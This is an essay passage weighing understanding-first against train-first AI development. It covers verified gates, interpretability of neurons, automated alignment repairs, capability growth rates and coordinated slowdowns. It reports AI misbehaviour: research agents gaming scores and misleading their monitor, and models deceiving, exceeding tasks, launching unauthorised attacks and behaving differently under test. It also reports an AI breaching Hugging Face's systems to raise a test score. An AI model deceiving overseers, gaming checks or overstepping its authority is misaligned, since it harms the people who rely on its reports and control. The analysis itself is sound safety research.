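Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network to discover a method, then discarding the network. Tegmark describes an example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, and an automatic tool then extracted the network's method as a Python program. The researchers translated the program into Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far larger than those in the training data.

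Binary addition shows why this kind of proof can be so short. A program that adds two numbers digit by digit, starting from the right, has to remember only whether it is carrying a one. At each step it adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result and keeps the new carry. The proof needs only one invariant. After i digits:

(answer so far) + carry × 2ⁱ = (first number so far) + (second number so far)

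This is true at the start, when everything is zero. If it is true after i digits, it stays true after the next one, because the new digit and the new carry together are worth exactly what the program just added, so it is true for numbers of any length. No amount of testing could show that. A proof about the network itself would also have to account for the rounding errors in its arithmetic.

The code replaces the network, so nobody has to prove that the two match. Errors in the extraction would be caught because the proof would fail. For tasks like this, the method avoids both the doubling of cases and the noise that Gross and colleagues could not overcome.

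Tegmark calls the addition program a "toy example" and says his group has tried a wider set of algorithmic tasks. Gross and colleagues mention similar work that turned very small networks into programs. A short program can do any of these tasks, and people can say exactly what the right answer is. Neither is true of recognising a face or advising a patient. Cyc's 30 million rules didn't amount to common sense, so a program extracted from a language model might be too large for anybody to read, and people would still have no specification to prove it against.

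The approach could still be valuable for parts of a larger system. A trained model might discover a better way to schedule trains or balance a power grid, and if that method were a compact algorithm, engineers could prove it safe and run it without the model. Tegmark hopes the approach will do much more. He thinks it should be illegal to release general AI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell medicines without them. Nobody could comply with such a law until the approach worked on problems far beyond arithmetic.

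### Proving the software around the model

Omohundro agrees with his critics that proofs about large transformers are unlikely to be practical. His main proposal leaves the model as it is and puts a gatekeeper between it and the world, as in ARIA's original programme. The model must submit a proof with each action.

A more modest approach is to prove properties of the ordinary software and hardware around the model, rather than of the model itself. Engineers could prove that the model's parameters can't leave the computer, that every message it sends is logged, or that the off switch works whatever the model does. Similar properties kept hostile testers inside the helicopter's Linux system. AI can now write many of the proofs.

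A verified gate protects people only from dangers that the software can recognise. It can block an unsigned DNA sequence, but it can't detect whether a polite, well-argued email is manipulative. Gates also have no effect on machines that lack them. When a critic suggested that a hostile AI might build its own equipment in a hidden place, Omohundro called the problem potentially huge. He said his long-term designs would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would take far more cooperation than any one company could arrange.

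The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is also broadly in favour of using AI to build verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on making AI itself safe, and considers it uncompetitive as an alternative to general AI. Omohundro answers that an AI that only solves formally stated problems, with a proof for each solution, could do anything people want done. This seems too optimistic, because people can't formally state most of what they want, and they buy AI assistants partly because they don't have to.

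### How far the comparison with software holds

The first premise of the argument against understanding-first development, that its burdens resemble those of proved software, understates the difficulty for a large trained model. The seL4 team faced 20 person-years of work, but it knew how to do the work and what would count as finishing. Nobody has a method for proving that a whole language model is safe. Automating the work with AI provers may not help much, because a prover can only find a proof that exists and is short enough to write down. If Gross and colleagues are right about the noise, many of the models that developers train today may have no such proof.

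The seL4 team also already knew what each part of the kernel was for. Researchers have to discover the equivalent facts about a trained network, and what they find is usually only roughly true.

In other respects the comparison overstates the difficulty. Software tools produced the competition's proofs, so an engineer can rerun the tool after a small controller is retrained, whereas the seL4 team had to repair its proof by hand. A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, although the network may lose accuracy. Most importantly, many useful guarantees don't require a proof about the network. Proving that a gate or an off switch works takes the same kind of effort as verifying ordinary software, and AI has already greatly reduced that effort.

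The premise therefore holds fairly well for small controllers and for the software around a model. The cost of verifying seL4 is a poor guide to what verifying the model itself would take, because both a method and a specification are missing, and a larger budget may not produce either. An understanding-first project that wanted to guarantee more than the software around a general assistant would have to build a different kind of model or accept a theory that falls short of proof.

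## How much has been learned by studying AI systems after training

A theory that falls short of proof might come from studying finished systems, since technology has often come before the theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and from the 1760s James Watt made engines use much less fuel. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson built thermodynamics on his answer around 1850. Companies that train AI before they understand it can argue that their field is where steam power was before Carnot, and that theory will follow once there are working systems to explain.

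### Engines before thermodynamics

In modern terms, Carnot's result is that an engine can turn at most this share of its heat into work, where the temperatures are measured from absolute zero:

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and cooling water at 20 °C (293 kelvin), the limit on efficiency is about 21%. Newcomen's engines reached around 1% at best. Builders had already found by trial that hotter, high-pressure steam worked better. The theory explained why and let them calculate how much more efficiency was possible.

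In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, used an award speech at machine learning's main conference to argue that the field had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked for metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought methods that nobody understood were fine for photo-sharing apps but not for healthcare or public debate. He quoted an engineer whose model's error rate rose from under 25% to nearly 100% after another team changed how some software rounded numbers. He called for more simple experiments and simple theorems to explain why the methods worked.

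Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before most of the theory of flight. He also said that a preference for theory had led most researchers to neglect neural networks for a decade or more, despite good evidence that they worked.

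LeCun's history is good evidence that people can build capable machines without a theory, as Nate Soares of MIRI also believed. Whether they can do so safely depends on what happens when a machine fails. Early boilers often exploded. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. But each explosion destroyed one boat or one factory, and engineers could examine the wreckage while other engines kept running. American engineers published a national boiler code about ten years after a 1905 explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory. By then thermodynamics was half a century old, so theory alone hadn't made boilers safe.

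Critics of train-first development doubt that the failures of advanced AI would stay local. A company runs many copies of one model, so they all share any flaw. A capable system might also behave well until it could do serious damage, and people might not get a second attempt. Defenders can answer that AI failures so far have mostly been limited, and that developers have learned from them. The analogy seems fair for those failures, but it doesn't follow that the failures alignment researchers fear would be limited too.

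### What a neuron does

Interpretability researchers examine and alter a trained network's internal calculations to find out how it produces its answers. The obvious parts to examine are the network's units, or neurons, but this seemed hopeless because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a type called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

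Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a single layer of a language model usually made it no better at predicting text than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Someone who fully understood the sparse autoencoder would therefore still not understand what made the original model so good.

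In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped treating complete reverse engineering of AI systems as its main goal. Its new approach was to choose concrete safety problems, try simple methods first, and judge its work by whether it helped solve them. Earlier that year the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests.

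Others have since become more hopeful about neurons themselves. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 paper by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these directions had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could make sense of only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure.

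According to Cammarata, a neuron comes to detect more patterns during training, each related to earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata also retrained the image model that contained the cat-and-car neuron, using the same data and size but later design improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been readable, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Engineers had made those improvements to help networks learn, so making the network more readable did not worsen its performance. That is encouraging for understanding-first developers, since networks that are easier to prove things about have tended to be less accurate.

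The essay is a self-described working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers a firmer test. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely relates to what a particular neuron responds to, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong signals with ones simulated from its description. This undid about 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

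Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the name "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

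Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. So several groups now agree that researchers can study the parts of a language model directly.

### From parts to behaviour

Knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing what the model will do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron signals in one model's expert layers and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed per token (a word or word fragment).

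| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number a person would have to follow still rose steeply. At one second per neuron, a person would need about 79 hours to follow the 286,000 neurons involved when the largest Gemma model processes one token. AI agents can read much faster, but then people have to trust the agents' summary.

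The 2.9% may also matter. It is an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations would barely affect it. Jason Gross and colleagues had a related problem with their compact proofs, where small leftover parts that looked like noise ruined the guarantee.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field's founders hoped for more than explanations of behaviour that people had already seen. In 2021 they suggested that interpretability might even anticipate the safety problems of models that nobody had built yet. Nothing in the work on neurons does that so far.

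Studying AI systems after training has helped with some present problems. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but help auditors find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. With most of the unlearning methods they examined, the knowledge seemed to be still there but hidden, even though the models did badly on tests of it. This is probably the best argument for looking inside models, because accurate test results could mislead a tester into thinking the knowledge was gone.

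### Repairs by trial and error

Developers can also fix a failure without understanding its cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

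1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, and a separate AI monitor checks the code for cheating.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. An evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if the model has become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

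The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising an honesty score from 60% to 80% would count as one half, because it closes half the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the benchmarks by multiplying these shares and taking a root, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

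The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers submitted theirs untested. But developers may still prefer agents, which cost about $4 an hour, to researchers, who cost $150.

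The agents often fell far short of closing the gap. In the flattery runs that Chen and colleagues used to test their setup, they closed only about 23 to 29% of it. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model for another chance at a higher score, and in eight cases by trying to mislead the monitor that reviewed their proposals.

In one early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for a more capable model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

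These results are good news for train-first development, since they suggest that the alignment tax for familiar failures could be very low. But they do little to explain why models deceive people. The agents tried things until the scores went up, much as engine builders did before Carnot, and starting them with a human researcher's idea made no difference.

The method also depends on knowing what to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark for a failure, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may be too rare to measure in today's models but dangerous in their successors. Others may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

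### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Testing after training can stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

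OpenAI found a serious problem in its tests before customers did, and accepted a commercial loss because of it. This counts against the view that train-first developers can't detect deception or won't act on it.

The case reveals much less about how many problems the tests miss. Suppose they catch a share d of all seriously flawed models. For every flawed model they catch, the number they miss is on average:

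(1 − d) / d

If tests catch 90% of flawed models, one gets through for every nine caught, while at 50% one gets through for every one caught. A single cancelled release is compatible with either rate, and a model that deceived the testers wouldn't be counted. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws and seeing whether auditors find them, as in Shone and Dunlap's work on hidden behaviours, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

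*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI had already released the model, and may have missed this behaviour or judged it acceptable.

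GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the results hard to interpret. It might behave better outside the simulation, or it might behave well in other tests because it knows they are tests. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the attacks concerning, partly because the model had described some of the targets as real. Better knowledge of the model's internal workings could help settle such questions, which behaviour alone leaves open.

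OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while it works on the failings. Its engineers can address the cause directly if they know what made the model more deceptive. Otherwise they will have to change the training and test again, and may end up with a model that has improved only on those two evaluations.

### Whether understanding is catching up

One measure of understanding, the share of neurons that researchers can describe, rose from under 2% to about 90% in three years, although the models and definitions differed. But the largest models also use far more neurons for each token, so the amount that researchers don't understand could grow even if they understand more every year.

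Bushnaq's estimate suggests a way to compare the two. Replace a model with the best available explanation of it, then ask how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performed as well as the explanation. If the original took r times as much, and the computing power behind leading models grows by a factor of g each year, then:

years behind = log r / log g

If g is 4, an explanation that kept a hundredth of the computing power would be about 3.3 years behind, and one that kept a tenth about 1.7 years. Understanding would be catching up if that gap shrank from one generation of models to the next. To find out, researchers would have to publish r for every leading model. Even then, r would describe average performance, not rare and dangerous behaviour.

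Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more practical measure, which is whether interpretability tools can make training produce the results people want. The essay criticises the guess-and-check way developers now train models. In its example, a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to see what the model is learning from each piece of text and let it learn only the arithmetic. Simply blocking the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way during training, but Goodfire says other methods work for fairly simple behaviours.

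This would be a middle course, with people gaining understanding during training instead of before or after it. One drawback is that a model trained with interpretability tools might learn to score well on them, which could make them less useful as the independent check on finished models that Dario Amodei hopes for. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, which might work if the two sets are different enough.

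Prediction seems a better measure than either of these. Before anyone tests a new model, its developers could write down which failures they expect and how often, then compare their forecasts with the results. Scoring the forecasts would reward what understanding-first developers want from a theory, and nobody could raise the score just by repairing failures afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to make such forecasts from the record of earlier models. At present, developers mostly learn how a new model behaves by testing it, so understanding is probably still falling behind capability, even though it is growing faster than a few years ago.

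A company could also test how well the people who decide whether to release a model understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety documents no longer prove that anybody understands the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document by itself. They would require a decision-maker to show sufficient understanding of the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why the decision has been framed that way. The decision-maker would have to explain each one, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

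A theory can meet the standard without being complete or strictly true. Barrett and colleagues allow simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision, as long as somebody identifies and defends them. Carnot's theory would have qualified, because his limit on the efficiency of engines was right even though he wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that engines never used up.

Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests for the company's decision-makers but haven't yet given the tests to anyone. The decision-makers would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For a leading AI model, that list would have to include why the model behaves as it does in most untested situations.

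## Whether an understanding-first project could keep pace

A developer that waited for such a list to get shorter would fall behind companies that kept training. The gap would depend on how quickly those companies improve their models, which researchers have measured in two ways.

### How fast trained models improve

METR, which tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

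The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

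Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that this price has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a score of 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a new model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

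Prices fall fastest for new abilities. The price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, a developer that reached every level a year late would miss the period when customers pay most.

### A fixed delay and a slower rate of growth

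Suppose a project is always L months behind its competitors, and everybody's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The competitors' horizon is then longer than the project's by a factor of:

2^(L/3.6)

With a 12-month delay, the project can do tasks about a tenth as long as the best competitor can. If the competitor can do 27-hour tasks, the project can do tasks of slightly under three hours. The gap would be about eightfold if the doubling time were 10% longer and about thirteenfold if it were 10% shorter.

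The gap stays tenfold for as long as the delay stays at 12 months. A project that grows more slowly keeps falling further behind. If it starts level with its competitors but doubles its horizon only every 7.2 months, the gap after t months is:

2^(t/3.6 − t/7.2) = 2^(t/7.2)

| Years since the start | Gap with a fixed 12-month delay | Gap at half the growth rate | Months behind at half the growth rate |
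|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 3 times | 6 |
| 2 | 10 times | 10 times | 12 |
| 3 | 10 times | 32 times | 18 |
| 4 | 10 times | 100 times | 24 |

One-off work causes a fixed delay. For example, the seL4 team spent nine person-years on tools and methods, most of which nobody would have to develop again. But work that has to be repeated for every new idea slows growth. MIRI's plan to understand each step before taking the next would have slowed growth, as would proofs that people had to repair by hand after each design change.

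The same checks can cause a fixed delay or a slower pace of development, depending on when a company does them. Suppose a company trains a new model every four months and needs two months to check each one. If it trains the next model during the check, customers get every model two months late, and the gap is only about 1.5 times. If it finishes each check before training the next model, a new model takes six months instead of four, and after two years the gap is nearly fivefold. Overlapping the work keeps the gap much smaller, but it means training a more capable model before knowing whether the last one was safe.

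Higher costs can also be converted into time. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a system that costs ten times as much to run will reach its competitors' present price after:

log 10 / log 13 ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months

By then the competitors' price will have fallen too, so the system stays 11 months behind. A fivefold burden, the figure Klein and colleagues gave for verified software, would put it seven to eight months behind. At the 4.7-fold rate for older abilities, a tenfold burden would put it about 18 months behind. These estimates are based on the cost of running a system, but proof mostly adds to the cost of developing it. A company with many millions of users could spread the development cost across them, so that it hardly affected the price.

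The calculations assume that both sides start level, which favours understanding-first development. When MIRI tried to replace gradient descent, it had no system that anyone could have tested, so it had no growth rate to compare. Competitors may also speed up, in which case each month of delay would leave an understanding-first project further behind. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, though a shortage of computing power for experiments might limit further gains.

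A project can be far behind its competitors and still be very capable. After two years at half its competitors' growth rate, a project that began with a 27-hour horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Its competitors' horizons would be ten times longer, but the project would still be far ahead of anything the public can use today. A tenfold longer horizon also may not be worth ten times as much to a customer.

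### Whether explicit software can replace learning

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool used by about a million programmers, doubts that a project could keep up if it relied on software instead of learning, and argues this in the October 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

1. Some people propose using AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI.
2. Explicit software, in which programmers or an AI write out each step, is better than machine learning for some tasks, and people should use it for those.
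3. For the tasks that machine learning does best, explicit software will not outperform it.
4. People will therefore keep using learned systems for those tasks, and somebody still has to deal with the risks.

Step 3 is a prediction with good evidence behind it. A short verified program adds numbers better than any network, but decades of work on Cyc never produced the common knowledge that language models learned from text. AI has become much better at programming since the talk, so explicit software can probably do more than it could in 2024, at least where people can specify the task.

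Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a policy of building only tools, and not agents that act on their own, would be unstable. With a few lines of code, a user could turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop which action would be best and having it write each answer as commands for a robot. This argument is convincing for a tool that answers any question, but it doesn't apply to a verified controller for a power grid, which has no way to take questions about robots.

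One reply to the main argument is that a safe system can be a hybrid, in which a verified gate restricts a trained model's actions. The hybrid gets better whenever the model does, so it can improve as fast as its competitors. If the gate blocked enough useful actions to halve the system's time horizon, the hybrid would stay 3.6 months behind an unrestricted model as both improved. But the delay would grow if models took on new kinds of work faster than people could specify what the gate should allow.

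Hatfield-Dodds objects to hybrids on grounds of safety, not speed. Proving that a gate enforces a specification leaves open whether the world model is accurate, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather people list the dangers and ask directly whether each one is real. But the two kinds of work overlap, because writing a good specification for a gate requires first deciding what it should prevent. Hatfield-Dodds favours a portfolio of methods and would keep verification in it.

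Another reply is that a narrow system may be enough. A grid controller competes with existing controllers and human operators, so METR's doubling time hardly matters to its maker. For decades, railway suppliers have sold software proved correct without keeping up with the rest of computing. But a safe grid controller doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous general system; at best, it makes the grid harder for such a system to attack.

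A safe system also doesn't have to be the most capable one. A company that needs help with eight-hour tasks may not care whether a model could also do eighty-hour ones, and it may care a lot about reliability. METR's horizons are for tasks that a model completes only half the time, and that success rate is far too low for flying an aircraft. If a safe system is 12 months behind, buyers have to wait a year for any given ability. Many could wait, but some can't, such as a company defending its network against attackers who use the best models they can get. A system that is good enough a year late is also useless in Kokotajlo's winner-takes-all contest.

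### What rules, courts and customers could change

These delays matter less if competitors face them too. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed principles for an American law on AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reviews them for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under these principles, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

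None of this would require a proof or a theory. But the power to block would make skipping safety work less profitable, because a company that skipped it might be unable to sell the result. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how the government uses it, since nobody can yet measure the risks well. Proof could settle some narrow disputes, such as whether a gate enforces its specification, because a regulator could check the proof without trusting the company. The regulator would have no similar way to settle whether the model behind the gate was safe.

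Courts could add to the pressure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from liability. Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

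The standard of reasonable care may also change. When a proof took 20 person-years, a court was very unlikely to call a company careless for not having one. Now that AI can prove that many programs never crash, omitting such a proof might start to look careless, at least for software that guards something dangerous. So liability would probably encourage companies to verify the software around a model long before it encouraged them to understand the model.

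Without waiting for a law, a large customer such as a government or a bank could refuse to buy an AI service unless the supplier proved that the software logs every action and that the off switch works. Suppliers could meet those demands at a cost they can estimate. But no supplier could prove that the model never deceives anybody. A customer that demanded such proof would have to drop the demand or do without AI, and most would probably drop it while their competitors use AI.

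### Slowing down alone and together

If two equal companies each spend six months on safety, they remain equal, but if only one does, the other ends up with a time horizon about three times as long. Each therefore has a reason to keep going whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

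Some people inside those companies want a way to slow down. An autonomous AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

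Anthropic has now slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei, its CEO, said the delay of six weeks or more was to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related work.

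*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is well short of the one or two years Amodei had earlier hoped for.

If Anthropic simply fell six weeks behind, its competitors' horizons would be about 1.3 times as long as its own. However, the AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and so does most progress.

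Two or three days would not help people working on a theory of AI. But the estimate is encouraging for anyone who wants a company to finish certain proofs before it trains its next model. If six weeks of preparation slows progress so little, a company could take that time, provided it can afford the lost sales.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were modest because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei has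 written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months.

Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling for predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of separate decisions by each company. Fudan University has published a summary of a report that similarly proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with checks that each has stopped. According to the report, a company that paused alone would lose its position without making the world much safer.

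### How long a halt would have to last

The international halt that MIRI wants would go much further. MIRI expects companies to build AI smarter than people before anybody knows how to align it, and thinks researchers understand far less than they need to. MIRI wants governments that aren't ready for a halt to prepare the legal powers and technical means to stop development later.

Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to continue, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

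Much of this disagreement is about how much time researchers need. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Lifland expects researchers to need many years before they can align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, and points out that America's lead over China is much shorter. If Lifland is right, only an international agreement could provide enough time.

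Under a halt, understanding-first researchers would no longer have to compete with companies training larger models, but they would still have to finish before the halt broke down. MIRI would keep the halt in place until people's understanding had changed drastically, with no fixed end date.

Past work gives only a rough idea of how long that might take. Cremers and colleagues needed about 12 person-months for their proof about Wi-Fi, so a two-year halt would be long enough for many such proofs. Problems that require new designs take longer. In 2019, researchers built a version of seL4 that protects against timing leaks, and the proof is still unfinished in 2026. New theories have taken longer still. Carnot published his theory 112 years after Newcomen's engine was pumping water, and Cantor's account of infinity came well over a century after 1700.

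Those theories came from a handful of people without computers, and a large modern effort should be faster. AI might speed it up further, though so far it has been better at proofs than at explanations. Soares and Yudkowsky are pessimistic enough to argue that people should first find ways to raise human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Nobody has a good estimate of how long a complete theory would take, but nothing in this record supports a plan that needs one within five years.

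A halt would also get harder to enforce. Suppose building a dangerous system costs $10 billion when the halt begins, and better chips and ideas halve the cost every year. After ten years it would cost about $10 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. The price of AI has been falling much faster than that. However, Epoch's figure is for running models, not training them, and a halt would remove some of the competition that drives prices down. Governments could slow the fall by restricting chips and research as well as training, but more people would then have to accept the restrictions.

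The theory would also need legal backing once it was finished. If governments lifted the halt without requiring companies to use the theory, companies could go back to training larger models without it. They would have little reason to change unless the theory helped them build better products.

### Who would have to accept each version

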